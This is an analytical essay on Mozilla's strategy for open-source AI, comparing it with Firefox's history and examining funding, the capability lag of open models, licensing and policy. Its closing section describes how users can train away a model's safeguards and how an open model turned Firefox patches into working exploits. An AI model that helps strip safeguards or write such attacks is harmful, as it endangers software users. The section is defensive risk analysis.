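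Open standards made switching practical because a new browser could display pages written in published formats. But many sites had been built for Internet Explorer's quirks, and some did not work in other browsers. Their owners began to fix them as more visitors arrived with Firefox. With up to a third of the market, Firefox was a very significant player, and its share gave website owners a reason to follow the standards. It is therefore odd that Mozilla says it succeeded "not by becoming a significant player in the browser market" but through an ecosystem.

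Antitrust law helped less directly. A court-approved settlement in 2002 barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers for installing rival browsers. But most people downloaded Firefox themselves, so the settlement probably helped mainly by making Microsoft more cautious. The European Commission went further and made Microsoft show Windows users a choice of browsers, but only from March 2010, after Firefox had peaked.

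Google's money had a larger effect. Mozilla's revenue rose from about $6 million in 2004 to $53 million in 2005, mostly from searches. Each new Firefox user brought in a little more revenue, and an extra download cost almost nothing, so Mozilla could use the money from new users to fund further growth. Google had reason to be generous because it did not want Microsoft to control how people reached its search engine.

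### Which of these conditions hold in AI

Developers in the alliance can build for free on models that companies spent billions of dollars training and whose weights anyone may now download. This gives them a much bigger head start than Firefox got from Netscape's code. But the models go out of date quickly, while Netscape's code stayed useful for years. Volunteers also wrote many of the improvements to that code on their own computers. They cannot train a large model that way, so someone has to keep paying for new ones.

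The leading AI companies are not neglecting their products. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and had replaced it with GPT-6 Astra by the autumn. In November it added a security model, GPT-6 Cyber, which its engineers used to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, according to Deutscher. A challenger can't expect companies that release models this quickly to pause for five years, so it has to offer something besides quality. Whether open models are close enough in quality for customers to choose them on price and control is a separate question.

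AI has some shared standards that make it easier to change models, but they help open models less than web standards helped Firefox. Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, and Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting models to other software, before handing it to a nonprofit. Web standards let Firefox show the same pages as Internet Explorer, which was most of what people wanted from a browser. What makes a closed model good is in its weights, so an open model can't gain it by accepting requests in the same format.

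Legal pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic is also weaker. No court has found that either holds an illegal monopoly, and that would be hard to argue while they are taking customers from each other. Surman has said that Washington's focus on competing with China makes it harder to win support for stronger AI regulation, according to Storyboard18. The judgment against Google does stop it from using search payments to keep rival AI products out of Firefox, which protects Mozilla's freedom to offer other models but doesn't improve them.

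AI differs from the browser business most in its economics. Each copy of Firefox cost Mozilla almost nothing and earned it money, but each answer from an AI model uses computing power. Around 300 million people used Firefox in 2009. Answering five questions a day from that many people would cost about $356 million a year at the old Mistral Small price, nearly three times Mozilla's AI budget. A popular AI project could go bankrupt if it had no way to charge for its use.

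Mozilla's partial reply is that the members of an ecosystem pay their own bills. An insurer that runs an open model on its own computers costs Mozilla nothing, however many letters the model sorts. Open models can also compete on price, which Firefox could not do because Internet Explorer was free. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for every request, and an efficient company can often run an open model for less.

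That advantage is smaller than it looks while investors are supporting the closed companies. OpenAI had about $2.09 in adjusted costs for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Some of this went on research and training, but customers are not paying the company's full costs. An open alternative has to compete with prices that OpenAI's backers help to keep low, and it usually has no such backers.

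AI today therefore resembles the browser market in that there is a large stock of free technology to build on and customers can switch easily. But it lacks a complacent market leader and a source of income that grows at almost no cost, which were probably the main reasons Mozilla could win with so little money.

### What happened to Firefox afterwards

Firefox's later history is a warning that more money may not make Mozilla more competitive. Google launched its Chrome browser in September 2008. Chrome was fast, and Google advertised it heavily, promoted it on its search page and later put it on Android phones. It overtook Firefox in late 2011 and Internet Explorer in 2012. As Firefox's share fell, Mozilla's income kept rising, from $104 million in 2009 to more than $500 million in 2016. Part of the fall in share reflects the spread of phones, on which Firefox was never popular. Even so,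 Mozilla now spends about ten times as much as it did in 2009, and Firefox has roughly a fifteenth of the market share it had then.

Mozilla can answer, with some justification, that the open web survived even though Firefox shrank. Web pages still follow public standards, and Google builds Chrome on Chromium, an open-source project that anyone can copy. Microsoft rebuilt its browser on Chromium in 2020. Mozilla largely succeeded by the test it prefers, which is whether openness thrives in the ecosystem.

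But control of the browser market became concentrated again, this time in Google, which Mozilla had helped to grow and now depends on. Google employs most of the people who work on Chromium and decides much of its direction. Similarly, a few large AI companies could publish excellent open-weight models and still determine what everyone builds by deciding what to release next and when to stop. Mozilla's investments might help get most developers using open models without making power over AI much less concentrated.

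Firefox OS is in some ways a better comparison than Firefox. Mozilla began work on this operating system for cheap phones in 2011. It wanted to loosen the hold of Apple and Google by running apps written in ordinary web code, which would work on any device. In February 2013 it announced the support of 18 mobile operators, and the first phones went on sale that summer. Mozilla stopped selling phones through operators in December 2015 and ended the project the following year.

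Mozilla faced two active, wealthy rivals this time, one of which gave away its operating system. Android phones became cheap enough to compete at the bottom of the market. The makers of popular apps saw little reason to write versions for a system with few users, and people did not want a phone without those apps. An alliance of operators could put the phones in shops, but it could not supply the missing apps. The lack of WhatsApp was a particular problem in the countries where Mozilla hoped to sell.

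KaiOS Technologies used Mozilla's open code to build a system for simple phones with buttons. It partnered with the large Indian operator Jio, persuaded WhatsApp to join, and by 2019 had its software on more than 100 million phones. Google invested in the company. Mozilla's work reached far more people after Mozilla gave up on it than before, because a company with better commercial partners could use the code. This supports the case for publishing code, but gives little reason for confidence in Mozilla's ability to choose successful projects or bring them to market.

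The analogy between Firefox OS and AI is imperfect. Open models don't need apps written specially for them, since tools such as any-llm let the same program use an open or a closed model. Developers also already download open models in huge numbers, so Mozilla is joining a successful movement, which it wasn't with Firefox OS. But Mozilla's approach worked against Microsoft when it had stopped trying to improve its browser, and failed against Apple and Google, which were still competing in phones.

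### Who else pays for open AI

Mozilla is far from the only backer of open AI, and this matters for whether its money makes a difference. The table lists some of the others:

| Recipient or fund | Money | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI, an American startup | $2 billion, October 2025 | Training large open-weight models |
| Mistral, the French company whose model Firefox recommends | €1.7 billion, September 2025 | Training models and selling services |
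| Ollama, an American startup | $65 million, July 2026 | Software for running open models on one's own computer |
| Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle | $152 million over five years, August 2025 | Open models for scientific research |
| Current AI, a public-private partnership | $400 million pledged, February 2025 | Data, tools and projects in the public interest |
| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | $500 million over five years, October 2025 | Grants to make AI serve people and communities |

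Reflection raised more in one round than the $1.4 billion Mozilla holds in reserves. Nvidia led the round, for much the same reason that IBM once paid for Linux. Private investment like this is by far the largest source of support for open AI, but it is also the least dependable, because investors expect a return and a company that gives away its weights may later stop.

Ollama is a more direct challenge to Mozilla's reasoning because it works on the same problem Mozilla identified. Its software makes downloading an open model and running it on a laptop nearly as easy as installing an app. Mozilla's llamafile does a similar job and also came out in 2023, but many more developers took up Ollama. Private investors have now given Ollama more than twice what Mozilla committed to the whole of Mozilla.ai. If making open models convenient is a good business, the market will fund it without Mozilla,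 and if it isn't, Mozilla.ai will struggle to support itself.

Ai2, founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, trains language models, which Mozilla's strategy does not include. It publishes the weights, code and training data, so its models come close to the strict definition of open source. Ai2 is receiving $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, half from the US National Science Foundation and half from Nvidia.

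Current AI started at a summit in Paris with funding pledges from the French government, several foundations and companies including Google. It hopes to raise a total of $2.5 billion. Its aims overlap with Mozilla's work on public-interest AI, and its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, previously worked on AI strategy at Mozilla. The Mozilla Foundation is one of Humanity AI's ten members, so some of the money in Humanity AI's row of the table may be Mozilla's own.

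Mozilla's AI spending looks surprisingly large next to that of the nonprofit and public funders. Its budget of about $130 million for one year is more than four times what Ai2 receives a year from this award, and more than the $100 million a year that ten foundations have together promised. But most of that budget probably stays inside Mozilla. At recent rates, its venture investments and grants together give outsiders only about $10 million a year, so Mozilla would need more than six years to match Ollama's funding round alone.

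### What Mozilla's money adds

Money spent on open AI makes a difference only to the extent that nobody else would have provided it, which weakens the fifth claim in Mozilla's argument. When the venture fund puts $500,000 into a popular $10 million round, another investor would usually have taken its place, and the startup would have raised the same amount. The fund probably spent about $7 million on the 13 companies it added in 2025 and 2026. If one in five of those companies would otherwise have gone without the money, Mozilla increased the group's total funding by about $1.4 million in nearly two years.

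The one-in-five figure is a guess. The true share is probably higher for very small companies such as Trail, and close to zero for one like Hugging Face. Mozilla's name may also attract other investors, and founders may value its advice. But most of the companies it has backed already had larger investors leading their rounds, and nothing it has published shows that its involvement drew in others.

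Mozilla's money is harder to replace where there is little profit to attract other funders. Few investors would pay for eight years of Common Voice, or give small grants to people with a working prototype but no business plan. Mozilla has spent the least on this part of its work.

Ownership may be Mozilla's most unusual contribution. A company with venture investors eventually has to be sold or listed, and its buyer may have other plans for it, as Hugging Face's users are finding out. Mozilla has no outside shareholders, so it could keep a useful tool open and independent for decades. That would be valuable to developers choosing what to build on. But Mozilla has to own something that many of them use, and so far its own AI tools are small. The exception is Firefox, where Mozilla can put an open model in front of its users for less than any startup could.

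Mozilla could also contribute more by redirecting its spending. For about $30 million a year, less than a quarter of its AI budget, it could match the combined support that Ai2 receives from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia. Ai2's models would still be far behind the best closed ones, but they would come with their data and code, and their future would depend a little less on Nvidia.

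## How close open models are, and what Mozilla adds to them

The best open-weight models are usually four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Developers use them heavily, but Mozilla estimates that they bring in only about 4% of the industry's revenue from AI models. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. Mozilla trains no large model of its own, but it contributes tools, a place in Firefox, and research and arguments meant to persuade developers and governments.

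### What Mozilla measured

Mozilla published the first edition of its *State of Open Source AI* in July 2026 and revised it in September. In the July launch post, Mozilla put the performance gap between open models and the best closed ones at "just 3%". In September, it reported that the best open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of its price, and two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. The scores came from an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 1 September, the top four models on the index were closed and the next four were open.

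The average hides large differences between tasks:

- **Website code:** Kimi K3 came first when developers compared models' work without knowing which model had produced it.
- **Work in a computer terminal:** it scored 88.3, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Real software repairs:** it scored 81.2, against 86.6 for Claude Fable 5.
- **Professional knowledge work:** it was 92 points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. On that scale, graders would prefer the closed model's work about 63% of the time.
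- **Finding several facts in a text of a million tokens:** another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, managed 41%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro managed 89%.

The models' own developers ran most of these tests. An insurer sorting letters might not notice the difference, but a law firm searching thousands of pages of contracts would.

### How to measure a lag in months

The simplest method compares release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as the time between the release of the first closed model to reach a given score and the release of an open model that matches it. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, nine points more than GLM-5.2. The method also measures the lag only on release days, and the lag grows every day until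 the next open model appears.

Epoch AI, a research institute, avoids that problem by measuring the lag every day and taking the average. It first combines many tests into a single index. For each test, it fits a curve of roughly this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − B)))

Here C is the model's capability, B is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI infers the difficulty from many models' results and sets the scale so that GPT-5's capability is 150.

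From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model trailed the leading model by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI. To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples the test results at random, recalculates the index, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead at least 5% of the time. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. On the scores alone, Kimi was at least five months behind, but the gap is small enough that Epoch AI's test might count the two as level. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

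Even that may overstate how close open models are. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their makers tune them more for the public ones. Companies that make closed models also keep some of their best ones unreleased.

Mozilla's own estimate is that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 12 hours. The task length that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best open model would manage tasks of about seven hours. Open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months, and would catch up in about 11 months if both rates held. That is a big assumption, because Opus 4.6 dates from February and Anthropic has released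 several stronger models since.

Open models are further behind in some specialised skills. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, puts them six to seven months behind in hacking and about seven in working out furniture assembly from photographs. The British government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months in hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

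| Ability | Lag of the best open models | Measured by | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI | May |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla, from METR data | September |
| Hacking | 4 to 7 months | British AI institute | August |
| Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI | October |
| Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI | September |

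### The gap after the November releases

Moonshot nearly closed the gap in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September, and Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, so the lag by the release-date method was about two months at most.

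Closed models pulled ahead again within weeks. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a harder set of tests, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46, according to the company's comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*. The company gave Anthropic's November release, Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 65, apparently on the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that month that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had entered in second place. A point on the new version is not equivalent to a point on the old one, but a 19-point lead is still large.

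Mozilla's "3%" and "three points" are therefore out of date. Its figure of about four months may still be a fair average, although Epoch AI's general estimate predates all these releases. Mozilla wrote that the gap "resets every release cycle". For a customer choosing a model for two years, the average matters more than the ranking in any one month.

The price advantage has also become less dependable. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 and $15 for K3, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). K3.1 Pro costs $10, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. In August, DeepSeek, another Chinese company, raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level.

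Closed models also compete at the low end of the price range. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that an average task in its tests cost $0.32 with the open GLM-5.2 and between $0.21 and $0.31 with closed models from OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The open DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. Customers who want the lowest price can usually find an open model, but not every open model is cheaper than its closed competitors.

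### Heavy use, little revenue

In its July post, Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report for a lower usage figure, 20% of tokens.

Open models have a much larger share on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many models. Among models from the ten largest laboratories there, closed models handled 60% of tokens in March 2026. By mid-June, open models handled 60%, according to *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026). In August, eight of the ten most used models on the service had open weights. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, and its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT, customers who buy directly from Anthropic, and companies that run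 open models on their own machines.

If open models have a third of use and 4% of revenue, they earn about a twelfth as much per token as closed models. If they have a fifth of use, they earn about a sixth as much. Price differences between comparable models explain only part of this gap. NeuronFeed reports that open models typically cost about a third as much as comparable closed ones, which would give them about 14% of revenue if they had a third of use. The rest is probably because people use very cheap open models for bulk work and pay for closed ones when the work is valuable.

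That choice can be sensible even when the models are close in quality. In July, an average task cost $0.94 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Claude Fable 5, so Kimi saved $1.81 per task. But if each failure took up an hour of a programmer's time, worth $100, and Kimi failed on just two more tasks in every hundred, the extra failures would cost an average of $2 per task, more than the saving. For sorting letters, where a mistake wastes only a few seconds, the cheaper model would clearly be the better choice.

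The same calculation helps explain how open models can become good enough for much of Anthropic's business without taking it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) said in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. It added that nobody had used DeepSeek's famous R1 model of 2025 for economically valuable work.

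### Why developers try open models and ship closed ones

It is also hard to get an open model into regular use, and this is the obstacle Mozilla hopes to remove. In a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% had put open models into production, meaning a product or service that people rely on, compared with 63% for closed models.

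Large companies are much better than small ones at deploying closed models (73% succeed, compared with 54%), but only slightly better at deploying open ones (57% compared with 53%). SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the barrier to using open models, large companies would have overcome it. It concludes that the software around open models is immature, a problem Mozilla.ai's tools are meant to fix.

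The argument is reasonable, but another explanation is possible. Large companies also have stricter legal and security departments, and closed providers offer them security certificates, terms for handling medical data and a promise not to retain it. Business customers may want a supplier they can hold responsible more than another tool. Business Standard (2026) reported from Mozilla's research that AI projects reached production 67% of the time when an established vendor helped and 33% when companies built everything themselves. If the lack of such a supplier is the main problem, Mozilla would do more good by selling support contracts than by publishing free libraries.

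In the survey, 27% of developers complained about the cost of computing, 26% about security and compliance, 24% about maintenance and 23% about the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Tools can help with maintenance and deployment, but they cannot make a very large model cheap to run. Kimi K3 needs at least eight servers with eight AI chips each, according to NeuronFeed. Few companies outside the technology industry have 64 such chips to spare, so most will rent Kimi from a hosting company. They can still change hosts, but they do not own the system in the way Mozilla's slogan "owners, not renters" suggests.

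### Who makes the best open models

Six of the seven highest-scoring models in Artificial Analysis' November comparison were Chinese. The table also includes three well-known Western models for comparison:

| Model | Maker | Country | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 46 | $1.54 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | China | 35 | $0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 33 | $0.18 |
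| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 | $0.90 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 31 | $0.18 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 30 | $0.18 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | China | 30 | $0.19 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 | $0.40 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI | United States | 18 | $0.23 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | United States | 14 | $0.11 |

Kimi is 11 points ahead of its nearest open rival, so the claim that open models are close to the frontier depends largely on one company. Mozilla's partner Mistral is well behind, and Reflection, which raised $2 billion to train open models, scores less than half as much as Kimi. An alliance that wanted to avoid Chinese models would have to accept a much wider gap with the frontier.

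Chinese companies could also stop publishing their models' weights, and Alibaba already holds some back. Epoch AI's table lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's service. Moonshot offers new models on its own service before releasing the weights, and it planned a 12-day delay for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The company could easily extend that delay to six months if it needed the money.

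If open releases ended, which Mozilla's strategy names as a threat to the whole plan, the effects would be gradual. Models already downloaded would keep working, but they would fall behind quickly. After a year without new releases, their lag behind closed models would grow from about four months to about 16. By Mozilla's figures, closed models could then handle tasks about eight times as long as open models could, compared with 1.74 times now.

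The supply of open models is growing for now. Mozilla noted in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights in the previous six weeks, and companies such as Nvidia have commercial reasons to keep publishing models. But Mozilla has little influence over these decisions, and nothing it has budgeted for would replace a model like Kimi.

### Washington, open weights and distillation

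Governments could interrupt the supply too. The United States debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed an open letter supporting open weights, NeuronFeed reported. An observer quoted in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) thought American laboratories were "clearly worried". He argued that their chief executives would hardly lobby Washington against open models unless they saw them as serious competition. They may also have safety reasons, but a company that sells closed models would benefit from a ban whatever its motives.

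A ban would probably hurt Mozilla's allies more than the Chinese developers. American hosting companies would have to remove the Chinese models and American startups would have to replace them, but copies elsewhere would keep working. Firefox has offered Alibaba's Qwen in Smart Window, so Mozilla might have to change its own product.

Accusations of distillation give supporters of restrictions another argument. To distil a closed model, a developer sends it a large number of questions and trains its own weaker model on the answers. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

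The dispute matters to Mozilla because if open models depended on copying closed ones, they could never get far ahead of them, and closed companies could widen the gap by blocking the copying. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot attributes that model's gains to much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Gains from such training would be hard to obtain by copying alone. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Moonshot and its rivals do not fully disclose their training data.

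### Why most open models are not open source

That missing account is also why none of the sixteen releases in Mozilla's survey met the strict definition of open source. Without it, outsiders cannot properly check whether the training data included private records, copyrighted books or the test questions. Developers have reason to withhold it, since a full description could help competitors and invite lawsuits.

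Licences are a second obstacle. Open-source rules forbid discrimination against any group of users or field of use. Epoch AI classes several well-known models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, as open weights with restricted use. The download page for Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro lists a custom licence instead of a standard one, so a company's lawyers have to read it before the company builds on the model.

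In August 2026 Mozilla promoted a different way to describe openness. It grew out of a 2024 meeting where Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts. Surman and his co-authors published the framework in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, and he summarised it in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*.

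The framework divides an AI system into parts, such as data, code, weights and documentation, and describes how open each part is. Kimi K3.1 Pro would rate well on weights, less well on its licence and poorly on training data. That might be enough for a hospital that wanted to adapt the model, but it would not be enough for a researcher studying the origin of its biases. The framework does not set one correct level of openness for every system.

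A scale that rates each part of a model is more informative than calling the model "open", and it could help governments write precise rules. A law that exempted open models from some duty, for example, could specify which parts a developer had to publish. But a scale without a minimum also makes it easier for a company to release one convenient part and advertise its openness. The Open Source Initiative's definition is stricter and gives developers a standard to reach. Mozilla could use both by showing Firefox users and investors how each model rates on every part and calling a model "open source" only if it meets the full definition.

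### Surman's case for middle powers

Surman proposes that middle powers build open AI together to reduce their dependence on American and Chinese companies. In his June commentary, he pointed out that the US government had recently suspended access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which showed other countries that Washington could cut off technology they relied on. A government that holds a model's weights does not face that risk. Mozilla had argued in its strategy that governments and public-interest organisations could meet the need for sovereign AI only by pooling their resources.

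Surman lists several commitments:

- Canada has made the development of open-source AI a priority in its national AI strategy.
- The EU has promised to support open alternatives at every level of AI technology, back startups and write procurement guidelines that favour open source.
- Britain has announced an Open Source Builder's Fund.
- Germany and Japan, among others, are considering how to include open source in their national plans.

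These are mostly separate national policies. Surman doesn't name a joint budget, shared laboratory or model that the countries have agreed to build, and he doesn't say how much money they have promised. Each government will also be tempted to support its own companies, as France has with Mistral, and the money would then be as scattered as before.

The computing for a single good model is affordable. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. A modern AI chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about 6.7 million hours, costing roughly $13.5 million at $2 an hour. A tenth of Mozilla's annual AI budget would cover that, and it would be a very small expense for Canada or the EU. The full cost is many times higher, because a laboratory also needs data, skilled staff and a long series of experiments, some of which fail. To keep up, it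 then has to repeat the whole process within months.

Reflection's low score suggests that money alone is not enough. Middle powers would also need to hire one strong team and fund it for years. Governments with competing interests may find that harder than raising the money. Mozilla could help by bringing governments together, and its Common Voice data would be useful for smaller languages, but Mozilla has no experience training a model of this size.

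### Weights that nobody can recall

Surman also argues that open-source AI is safer because anyone can "look under the hood". Critics object that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. If Anthropic discovers that criminals are using Claude, it can close their accounts, improve its filters or withdraw the model. Moonshot can't do any of this with copies of Kimi on other people's computers, and users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

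Firefox provides an example of the danger. Mozilla develops the browser in public, so the code for a security fix can appear before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that the open model GLM 5.3 could use such fixes to work out the original flaws and write working attacks. The attacks needed only one click from the victim, covered six Firefox releases, and cost roughly $1,000 each.

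Moonshot tried to reduce this risk by cutting hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Maier said the company was unusually frank about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write attacks. Removing knowledge is more robust than teaching a model to refuse, because a user has to train the missing skill back in. A determined group could still do that with its own data, and other developers are free to skip the precaution.

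In its framework, Mozilla instead judges safety by the whole system, including the filters and rules around a model. This approach suits a bank or a hospital, which wants its safeguards to work, but it does little against a criminal who runs the weights on a private machine and controls the whole system.

Supporters of open weights have a better reply, which is that if closed models can find flaws four to seven months before open ones, defenders have that long to repair them. Mozilla did this with hundreds of Firefox bugs in the spring. But most organisations lack Mozilla's early access and engineers, and defenders will have less time if open models get closer to the frontier, as Mozilla wants. A lag of two months would leave many hospitals and small software projects exposed.

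The risk also depends on what a model can do. A model that writes good letters or translates Kinyarwanda poses little danger when anyone can download it, so banning all open weights would sacrifice a lot for a modest gain in safety. A more proportionate rule would require testing the strongest models for hacking and biological knowledge before release, though it would need China's cooperation to cover most of the leading models. Even without such a rule, Mozilla can reduce the danger to Firefox by keeping the code for a security fix private until the update is ready to install.
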